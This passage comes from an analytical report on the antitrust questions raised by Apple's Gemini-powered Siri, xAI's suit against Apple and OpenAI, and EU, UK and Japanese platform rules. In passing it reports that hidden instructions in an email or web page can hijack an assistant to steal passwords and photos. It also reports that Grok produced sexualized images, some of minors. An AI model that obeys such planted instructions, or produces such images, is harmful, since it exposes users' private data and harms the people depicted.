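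If Apple could not compete, the low price is less reassuring. Apple has more money and better distribution than almost any company, so a startup would have little chance where Apple failed. Kshirsagar also noted that each of Apple's three options had a cloud giant behind it: Google itself, Microsoft for OpenAI, and Amazon for Anthropic. He recognized that both explanations could be true. Models might become interchangeable while only a few groups of companies could afford to make them, and those companies could then keep prices up without any one having a monopoly.

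He suggested watching whether models became more alike, where Apple put its own money, and whether the cloud companies competed on price. The evidence on prices is mixed. In July 2026 the main American developers charged between $4.25 and $50 for a million tokens of output, according to Rolfes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $12. A true commodity would not have a twelvefold range of prices, but a low price per token can also be misleading. Rolfes compared models by the cost of a finished task:

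cost per finished task = (a + F(1 − p)) ÷ p

Here *a* is the price of one attempt, *p* is the chance that it succeeds and *F* is what a failure costs the customer. Rolfes set *F* at $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. On that basis, a completed task cost $2.56 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at 60 cents an attempt and a 90 percent success rate. Meta's Muse Spark cost only 13 cents an attempt, but its 75 percent success rate raised the cost of a completed task to $5.83. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 26 cents an attempt and an 88 percent success rate, cost $2.62 per completed task.

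The success rates are assumptions, and small changes in them affect the results. If Gemini succeeded as often as Opus, its cost would fall to $2.18 and it would be the best buy of the three. The cost of failure, *F*, matters even more. Rolfes put it near zero for work in which mistakes do little harm, which probably includes many Siri requests. If *F* is zero, Gemini costs about 30 cents a task and Opus 67 cents. For ordinary Siri requests, Apple may well have treated models as a commodity and bought a cheaper one, which fits Bloomberg's report that price helped Google win. Failure matters more for an assistant that pays bills or changes travel bookings, because a mistake could cost the user money and damage Apple's reputation.

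Companies can switch AI suppliers more easily than people change their search defaults. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited by a16z, around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about four in ten used both. But free models that anyone can download and run have put little pressure on the leaders. Their share of American business use fell from 19 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, according to Menlo Ventures.

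Apple's behavior does not settle the question either. It has kept building models, which suggests it sees the deal as a stopgap until its own technology is ready, but it needed Google's help to make those models good enough.

Kshirsagar's mixed answer fits this evidence best. Apple had several suppliers to choose from and paid a price that a monopolist would hardly have accepted, but all of them belonged to a very small group that Apple had not managed to join. If the small number of suppliers is the problem, blocking the Gemini deal would do little about it, since Apple would probably have turned to Anthropic or OpenAI. Kshirsagar suggested that regulators might have to consider separating the companies that make models from the cloud businesses that supply the computing. For Google, that would mean splitting Gemini from its cloud and chips, but it would not involve Android or Chrome.

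## Musk's own stake and the xAI lawsuit over ChatGPT on the iPhone

xAI also builds large models, but it is missing from press accounts of Apple's search for a supplier, which name only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no public sign that Musk ever bid for the contract that Google won. He did want Grok built into the iPhone, though. When he criticized the Gemini deal, two of his companies were already suing Apple and OpenAI because ChatGPT had been given a place there and Grok had not.

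### What Musk's companies had at stake

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, three weeks after Musk's post, and raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In its filing, the company estimated its potential markets at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93 percent of that to AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Companies tend to make generous estimates before selling shares, but Musk was still asking investors to value a rocket and satellite company largely for its prospects in AI.

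Those prospects were uncertain. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million users a week, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. xAI had an operating loss of about $6.36 billion in 2025 and spent roughly $12.7 billion on data centers and other capital projects, according to Particle News's summary of the filing. A place in Siri could have brought Grok many new users at little cost, but a much better Siri gives iPhone owners less reason to download Grok.

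SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, under an agreement that either company can end at short notice. Anthropic pays SpaceX more in a month than Apple reportedly pays Google in a year. There is no public evidence that the agreement existed in January, so it probably does not explain Musk's post. But Anthropic was a major SpaceX customer by July, when Musk called it the leader in AI.

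Musk's companies also depend on Apple and Google to distribute their apps, which gives him reason to resent their power over his business. Early in 2026, American lawmakers demanded that both companies remove Grok and X from their app stores because Grok had produced sexualized images of women and sometimes minors. One group of researchers estimated that it had produced about 3 million such images, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

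### What the lawsuit claimed

X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on August 25, 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) begins by describing "two monopolists joining forces", Apple in smartphones and OpenAI in generative AI chatbots. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the alleged scheme and award them billions of dollars in damages.

The dispute went back to June 2024, when Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Siri and a few other features could pass a question to ChatGPT but to no other company's chatbot. The plaintiffs said this gave OpenAI sole access to billions of users' prompts, which it could use to train its models. They argued that ChatGPT would improve and attract more users, and so more prompts, while Grok and other rivals went without the data. Judge Mehta had described a similar loop in search.

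Apple's alleged motive was to protect the iPhone. If people mainly use their phones for a chatbot that works equally well on any phone, they have less reason to pay extra for an iPhone. On this theory, Apple would prefer one partner it could manage to many strong independent AI apps. The theory's weakness is that OpenAI was the strongest of those independent companies, and Apple was helping it grow.

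Musk's second grievance was about the App Store. Two weeks before the suit, he had accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in the store's rankings and threatened to sue, according to Fortune (2025). He was also angry that Apple never put Grok on its "Must Have" list of apps. The plaintiffs argued that Apple would have had no reason to hold back X and Grok without its deal with OpenAI, as Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition* reported.

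Apple replied that the App Store was "designed to be fair and free of bias", in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac. PBS noted that the AI apps DeepSeek and Perplexity had at times topped the store's AI rankings in some countries since the ChatGPT deal. They probably could not have done so if Apple had fixed the charts for OpenAI. But Apple's staff choose the apps on its curated lists, so their chart success does not show that Apple treated Grok fairly on those lists.

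### How many prompts the deal could have kept from rivals

The judges in *Microsoft* wrote that an exclusive deal usually has to close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of a market to violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. For chatbots, the calculation might be:

share closed to rivals = prompts reserved for ChatGPT by the deal ÷ all chatbot prompts

The share of prompts the deal closes off depends on which Siri requests count as reserved for ChatGPT. In an invented example, people send 100 million prompts a day directly to chatbots and make 100 million requests to Siri, which passes 2 million of them to ChatGPT. If every Siri request counts as a lost chatbot prompt, the deal closes off 100 million out of 200 million, or 50 percent. If only the requests that reach ChatGPT count, it closes off 2 million out of 102 million, or about 2 percent.

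OpenAI attacked the plaintiffs' arithmetic when it asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025). The lower figure in the example is closer to the deal's effect at the time, because people mostly ask Siri to do things that need no chatbot, such as setting timers and making phone calls. That figure might understate the long-term effect if people asked Siri harder questions as it improved. Even so, rivals could reach every iPhone owner through their own apps.

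When Apple announced the feature, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT without an account, which also weakened the claim about training data. OpenAI's ordinary data policies applied to people who connected an account. The plaintiffs would have needed to know how many people did that, and how useful their prompts were to a company that already had hundreds of millions of users.

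### Whether the agreement was exclusive

Apple and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit on September 30, 2025. Apple's lawyers called the agreement "expressly not exclusive" and said it was widely known that Apple intended to add other chatbots, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple, OpenAI ask U.S. judge to dismiss Elon Musk’s lawsuit over competition* (2025). They also said there was nothing wrong with choosing OpenAI first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) suggested that the remark about other chatbots probably referred to Gemini.

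The two sides were using "exclusive" differently. Apple meant that the deal was not exclusive because its contract allowed other partners. The plaintiffs could point out that, more than a year after the announcement, ChatGPT was still the only chatbot in Siri. A contract without an exclusivity clause can still be exclusive in practice, for instance if the phone maker loses money by adding a second partner. Mehta had considered the practical effect of Google's contracts in this way. But a company may also have only one partner because it has not finished work on adding the next, which is not an antitrust violation. The contract and Apple's internal plans would have helped show which explanation was right.

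OpenAI accused Musk of "a campaign of lawfare". He had co-founded the company and later left, and he and his companies had sued it several times. Constantin (2026) reports in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that a jury rejected one of his claims in May 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that xAI's separate trade-secrets suit against OpenAI had been dismissed twice by July, when OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees. That record helps explain OpenAI's accusation, but the iPhone suit raised different questions.

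### What the judges decided

On November 13, 2025, Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead, which allowed xAI to gather evidence. In deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they could amount to a violation. Pittman said that his order was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider the disputed facts later, CTV News reported. According to MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.’s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025), he thought the issues were better suited to summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a trial is needed.

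By January 2026, less than five months into the case, the court file had more than 135 entries. In one dispute over evidence, the plaintiffs asked for OpenAI's source code, arguing that they needed it to show that Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone too. OpenAI had already handed over technical documents on the connections between ChatGPT and Apple's software. It also offered to agree that neither side would rely on source code, or to give up any source-code-based argument that adding Grok was technically infeasible. The plaintiffs refused both offers.

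Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied the request in an *Order* (2026) dated January 22. He wrote that the plaintiffs were making a competitor choose between handing over its most sensitive information and admitting that Grok could have been integrated. He did not see how the code would show whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if the code had been relevant, he wrote, the plaintiffs should first have tried less intrusive ways to get what they needed. Ray did not decide whether Apple could have added Grok, and he left the plaintiffs free to look for other evidence that it could.

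### The settlement with Apple

On September 14, 2026, X Corp. and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple and asked to dismiss them with prejudice, which means they cannot file them again. Apple did not object, and Pittman granted the request the same day (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The claims against OpenAI remained.

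Neither side disclosed the terms. Apple may have paid, promised something or given nothing, and the plaintiffs may have decided their case against it was weak. No judge or jury decided whether Apple had broken the law, so the dismissal is not evidence for either side. Unless Musk's companies gave up the right in the settlement, they can probably still sue over the Gemini deal, because it came after their complaint and involves a different supplier.

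The next day, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement terms, saying they might undermine the remaining claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Pittman ordered the parties to show him the agreement privately. The court then refused OpenAI's request because the settlement was not relevant to the case against it, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported. That appears to be the latest public step in the case.

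One obvious guess is that Apple promised to let Grok into Siri. Apple released iOS 27 on the day of the settlement, and according to *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), its hidden code for outside assistants could even let an app replace the server model that Siri AI uses. But Apple must have written that code well before September, and no public evidence connects it to the settlement. The court's ruling is a slight reason to doubt the guess, because OpenAI could have used such a promise to argue that its own place in Siri was not exclusive. The judge may also have thought that a promise made in 2026 was irrelevant to what happened in 2024 and 2025.

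### What the Gemini deal did to the case against OpenAI

The Gemini deal supports Apple's main defense. If the ChatGPT agreement had reserved Siri's AI features for OpenAI, Apple could hardly have rebuilt Siri with Google's help. The deal also makes a lasting alliance between Apple and OpenAI look unlikely. After a month with the new assistant, Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, concluded that its chatbot abilities would be a serious threat to OpenAI. Zimmermann (2026), in *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*, reported that Apple sued OpenAI in July, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to speed up its hardware work. The two companies were not behaving like partners in a shared monopoly, although they could have conspired earlier and fallen out since.

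xAI still has an answer. The Gemini chatbot itself has no place in Siri, so ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot there when iOS 27 came out, just as the complaint said of earlier versions. The agreement could also have barred rival chatbots while leaving Apple free to buy models for its own assistant. And a deal made in January 2026 cannot undo any harm that Grok suffered before then.

The deal weakens the claim about the future more. The plaintiffs feared that Siri would send OpenAI more and more prompts. Siri AI now answers many difficult questions itself, so users have less reason to use ChatGPT through Siri. An order opening that feature to Grok would therefore be worth less to xAI than in 2025, though xAI could still seek damages for the earlier period.

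### Whether the lawsuit supports Musk's criticism of Google

In both of Musk's complaints, Apple chose a company that was already strong in AI, and smaller rivals lost a chance to reach iPhone users. But differences in the details make the case against Google harder to argue.

| | The suit over ChatGPT | The criticism of the Gemini deal |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Smartphones and AI chatbots | Musk named none |
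| Who has too much power | Apple and OpenAI | Google |
| What the supplier gets from Siri | Users under its own name, and allegedly their prompts | Reportedly a fee, but no user data, according to both companies |
| What rivals lose | A place in Siri and prominence in the App Store | A contract to supply Apple |
| How they could still reach iPhone users | Their own apps | Their own apps, and perhaps a place in Siri later |

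The lawsuit is also in some tension with Musk's criticism of the Gemini deal. If OpenAI had a monopoly in chatbots, as the suit alleged, then Apple's choice of Google should weaken it and make the market more competitive. xAI could reply that the market would only go from one dominant company to two, and that Grok would still not be one of them. That is a reasonable reply, but it is about a market with few competitors, while Musk's post was about one company having too much power.

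The suit makes more sense as a complaint about Apple, which decides which AI companies get into Siri and which apps to promote. Grok would be in the same position whether Apple favored OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. When Musk criticized the Gemini deal in January, he did not mention Apple's power.

### Why his interest matters, and why it does not settle the question

Musk had reasons to object to the Gemini deal whether or not it was bad for competition. A company can lose customers because a rival unlawfully shuts it out or because the rival makes a better product. The US Supreme Court recognized this problem in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), in which bowling alley owners sued a company that had bought failing alleys and kept them open. The owners wanted the extra profits they had expected to earn once those alleys closed. The Court ruled that they could not recover them, because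 antitrust law does not protect a business from losing money to more competition.

A little probability theory shows how much weight his objection deserves:

odds that the deal is harmful, after he objects = odds before × P(he objects if it is harmful) ÷ P(he objects if it is harmless)

If Musk would object to 90 percent of harmful deals and 80 percent of harmless ones, his post should raise the odds that this deal is harmful by only an eighth. An objection from an expert with no stake, who would object to 60 percent of harmful deals and 10 percent of harmless ones, should raise them sixfold. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for anyone who would complain in either case. His post is a reason to examine the deal, but it is very weak evidence of whether the deal is harmful.

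Musk's interest does not make him wrong about, for example, Google's share of browsers. Competitors are often the first to notice when they are being shut out of a market, and they may know more about it than regulators do. The search case against Google relied partly on testimony from former competitors, such as Neeva's co-founder Sridhar Ramaswamy, which the court could check against contracts, internal documents and market data. Musk has offered no comparable evidence about the Gemini deal.

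Musk can also be accused of doing what he criticizes in others. He controls an AI company, a social network that promotes its chatbot, and the satellite internet service Starlink. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this accusation in August 2025, when Musk was complaining about the App Store. In remarks quoted by HODL FM, Altman accused Musk of manipulating X's algorithm to hurt competitors, asked whether he would sign an affidavit denying it, and promised to apologize if he did. Musk called Altman a liar and pointed out that Altman's post on X had drawn 3 million views.

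A popular post does not prove that X treats competitors fairly, and Altman had his own reasons to attack a man who was threatening to sue over ChatGPT. Musk's companies also distribute AI much less widely than Google does. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March, and only about a fifth of them used Grok's AI features. But if owning several ways to reach people makes an AI company too powerful, that standard also applies to SpaceX as it grows. Musk is inconsistent if he rejects it for his own companies, though Google would still have Android and Chrome.

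## Other competition rules that could reach Siri and Gemini

The search judgment applies only to Google, and only in the United States. Most of the other rules that could affect Siri and Gemini are about phones, so they concern Apple as much as Google. Ordinary competition law requires proof of harm to competition, but the EU, the UK and Japan have added laws that let regulators impose duties on the largest platforms without such proof.

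| Law or case | Supply of the model | Placement of the assistant | Users' ability to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, applied to iOS and Android | Only models that run on the phone | Phone makers can still choose the default | Rival assistants get the same phone functions as Siri or Gemini |
| The same act, if it covered an assistant directly | No | Users choose a default from a list | Users can change the default easily |
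| UK rules for mobile platforms | No | Depends on the duties the regulator sets | Depends on the duties the regulator sets |
| Japan's smartphone law | No | iPhone users can give the side button to another assistant | Rival apps get equal access to phone functions |
| *United States v. Apple* | No | Not directly | Aims to make it easier to switch phones |
| Ordinary competition law | Could strike down exclusive terms | Could stop payments that shut out rivals | Only indirectly |

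### How the EU could regulate an assistant

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists ten kinds of service, including operating systems, browsers, app stores and virtual assistants. It imposes duties on a company only for services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The Commission presumes that a service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner has either €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion. The company can dispute this, as Apple did successfully for iMessage. The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds after an investigation, as it did with the iPad's operating system.

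As of September 2026, the Commission had not designated any assistant, according to Constantin. In March, European commercial broadcasters had asked it to designate smart television systems and assistants, including Siri, by the route it had used for the iPad. They presumably care because an assistant can determine which program or app a viewer sees first.

In its first review of the DMA, published on April 28, the European Commission called the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI and declined to add AI as a new category. The law's list of services therefore still includes assistants but does not name foundation models. A model could still be covered as part of a listed service, because the DMA's duties already apply to AI built into a designated service, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The Commission designated iOS and Android in 2023, so it can act on Siri and Gemini through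 the phones' operating systems.

Designating Siri itself would also require Apple to show a choice screen, asking people to pick a default assistant from a list of the main ones when they first used Siri. The evidence on such screens is mixed. Asking people to choose made almost no difference in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but Mozilla reported that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA brought in a choice screen for browsers. Firefox started from a small base, so the gain did little to change the market.

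### Opening Android to Gemini's rivals

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires the owner of a designated operating system to give other companies free access to the functions its own services use. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued a binding decision on what this means for AI on Android. In *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission considered Gemini "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices" because of Google's technology and Android's reach. About 60 percent of European mobile users have an Android phone. The part of Musk's complaint that concerns Android is similar, but he did not give these reasons.

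The decision covers 11 functions. To reorder someone's groceries, for example, Claude would have to respond to a spoken wake word even when the screen is off, read the shopping list in another app, then open the supermarket's app in a hidden window and place the order while the person does something else. Android reserves most of these abilities for Gemini. Google must open them to other assistants by August 1, 2027, and within another year it must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. When Google gives Gemini new abilities within these functions, it must give them to rivals at the same time.

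A rival can use the functions without being the phone's default assistant. But phone makers may still choose the default and sell that position, so the decision does not stop Google from paying Samsung to feature Gemini. The decision addresses the disadvantage a rival still faces after someone has chosen it, and people who never think about which assistant to use will probably stay with Gemini.

Under the decision, other assistants must also be able to use Gemini Nano, Google's small model that runs on the phone, on the same terms as Google's own services, or to install their own model. Access to Gemini Nano would help small companies that cannot afford to build a model, but it could also make more assistants dependent on Google.

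When the Commission opened the proceedings in January, Google objected that Android was already open and that more rules would put privacy, security and innovation at risk. The Commission answers that users must consent before an assistant gets access and that EU privacy law still applies. It also says that the measures require no new hardware and so will not make phones more expensive.

The Commission made a concession on security by allowing Google to require that assistants meet privacy and security standards for five of the most sensitive functions, including control of other apps. Google or an independent body will certify the assistants that pass and must answer each application within four weeks.

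Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticizes this arrangement because Google will write the detailed criteria, approve the outside certifiers and be able to suspend a competitor it considers dangerous. The five functions are also the ones a rival assistant needs most. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). The analysis suggests that the Commission probably changed its approach because an assistant that can act inside other apps is riskier than a smartwatch or headphones. That seems a good reason for some screening, but it does not explain why Google should have so much control over it.

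A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors from January 2027, and chatbots that offer search can apply. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that neither decision imposes a fine. But if Google fails to comply with the DMA, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $40 billion based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue. PPC Land reported in July that another DMA case, over whether Google favors its own services in search results, was still unresolved. That case also concerns Gemini's role in AI Overviews.

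### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Article 6(7) applies to iOS too, and Apple blames it for keeping Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explained that European Mac users were still due to get the assistant because the Commission has not designated macOS.

Apple says the Commission's reading of the law would let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing control. It points to research showing that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Such an attack may need only a hidden instruction in an email or web page that the assistant reads. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

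The Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU" (Geo News, 2026). According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he said Apple had failed to develop a way to open iOS that met the EU's privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Apple's phased launch and the Commission's "exemption" may well be the same proposal. Under either description, Siri AI would have had a head start of up to 18 months over other assistants on the iPhone.

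Apple's security concern is serious, but it also applies to Siri AI, because a malicious email can mislead any assistant that reads it. Apple can test its own assistant and fix it quickly, but it knows much less about another company's. This difference supports making rivals pass a test, which the Commission later allowed on Android, more than it supports making them wait.

Apple could also complain of unequal treatment. In July the Commission gave Google more than a year to open Android, and Gemini can keep its exclusive functions in the meantime. The reason may be that Gemini was already on European phones, so the Commission could only set a deadline for ending its existing advantage over rival assistants, whereas launching Siri AI on Apple's terms would have created a new one.

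The two sides have since softened their tone. Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, spoke by video on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In October, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones on November 2, when mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported a journalist's impression that the prospects were better than Apple's public wording suggested. The site's own guess is a launch in spring 2027.

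Regnier objected that other AI agents would not have an equal chance on the iPhone. He would presumably have objected just as much if Apple had built Siri AI alone, since the DMA's access rule does not depend on who supplies the model. The dispute has nevertheless limited what Google gains from the Gemini deal in Europe.

### The UK and Japan

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in an activity where it has substantial and entrenched market power. In October 2025 it gave Apple and Google this status for their mobile platforms, meaning their operating systems, app stores and browsers. The CMA can set rules on access to the phone functions that assistants need, although assistants are not a separate category.

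The status lasts five years and imposes few duties by itself. The CMA has to write specific requirements for each company or accept commitments instead. In February 2026 Apple and Google offered commitments on how they run their app stores, and Apple also offered a process for developers to request access to iOS functions. An AI company could use this process to ask for some of the access Siri has, but Apple could still refuse, which makes it much weaker than the EU's right of access.

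The CMA also gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. The UK search regime therefore covers Gemini's answers on the search page but not in the Gemini app.

Japan's smartphone law took full effect in December 2025 and applies to Apple and Google. It regulates operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. As in the UK, assistants are not a separate category, but the owner of an operating system must let other companies' apps use the system's functions with the same performance as its own apps.

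Since iOS 26.2, Apple has let iPhone users in Japan set the side button to open another company's voice assistant, provided its developer supports the feature. This gives a company such as xAI access to the button that it could not get from Apple in the United States, although its app would still lack Siri's access to the rest of the phone.

Apple has more room to refuse access in Japan than in the EU. The Japanese law allows refusal for security, privacy or the protection of children, if no less restrictive measure would work. The EU's Article 6(7) mentions only the "integrity" of the device and its software. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission said in its earlier decision on Apple that lawmakers had considered and rejected adding security and data protection as separate grounds. On that reading, much of what Apple says about Siri AI is legally irrelevant unless it can show that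 other assistants would damage the system itself.

### The American case against Apple

The US has no equivalent of these laws. American companies generally do not have to help their competitors, even if they have a monopoly, as the Supreme Court emphasized in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple under the Sherman Act in New Jersey in March 2024. The case, *United States v. Apple*, accuses the company of monopolizing smartphones by hindering products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone. The five examples are "super apps" that contain many smaller programs, games streamed from the cloud, messaging between iPhones and other phones, rival smartwatches, and digital wallets. xAI later made a similar argument about chatbots in its own suit. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the government's case, which allowed both sides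 to start gathering evidence.

Apple says the suit would let the government design its products and would make the iPhone less private and secure. The government replies that Apple invokes privacy when doing so helps its business. For example, it says Apple takes billions of dollars from Google to make Google the default search engine, even though more private search engines exist.

The complaint is older than both Siri's link to ChatGPT and the Gemini deal, and assistants are not among its five main examples. If the government won, a court could order Apple to open more of iOS, which would probably help Grok and Claude too. But this would reduce Apple's power, not Google's. Google makes Android and its own phones, so it is one of the competitors that Apple allegedly held back.

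### Who could examine the supply contract

The platform laws do little to regulate Google's sale of a model to Apple. The Commission's two investigations into whether to designate a cloud service under the DMA concern Amazon and Microsoft, so they don't cover the Google data centers that run Siri's largest model.

An authority that objected to the contract itself would have to use ordinary competition law, which in the EU covers agreements that restrict competition and abuses of a dominant position. The Commission used it in 2018 to fine Google for, among other things, requiring phone makers to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store. The EU's highest court confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion on July 2, 2026, PPC Land reported. The case shows that EU competition law can apply to how Google distributes its products, but the final ruling came eight years after the Commission's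 decision. It would be a better precedent for a complaint about Gemini on Samsung phones than for one about the Apple deal, because Samsung needs the Play Store, while Apple needs nothing from Google to sell iPhones.

In the US, the Justice Department can ask for the contract under the search judgment. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. It did this in 2024 to study investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff published a report a year later. Both agencies usually keep investigations confidential, so either could have asked about the Gemini deal without the public knowing.

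If the contract is neither exclusive nor tied to the search default deal, an authority would have to argue that Apple may not buy the model it prefers from a company that is already large. Neither American nor European competition law has a general rule against such a purchase.
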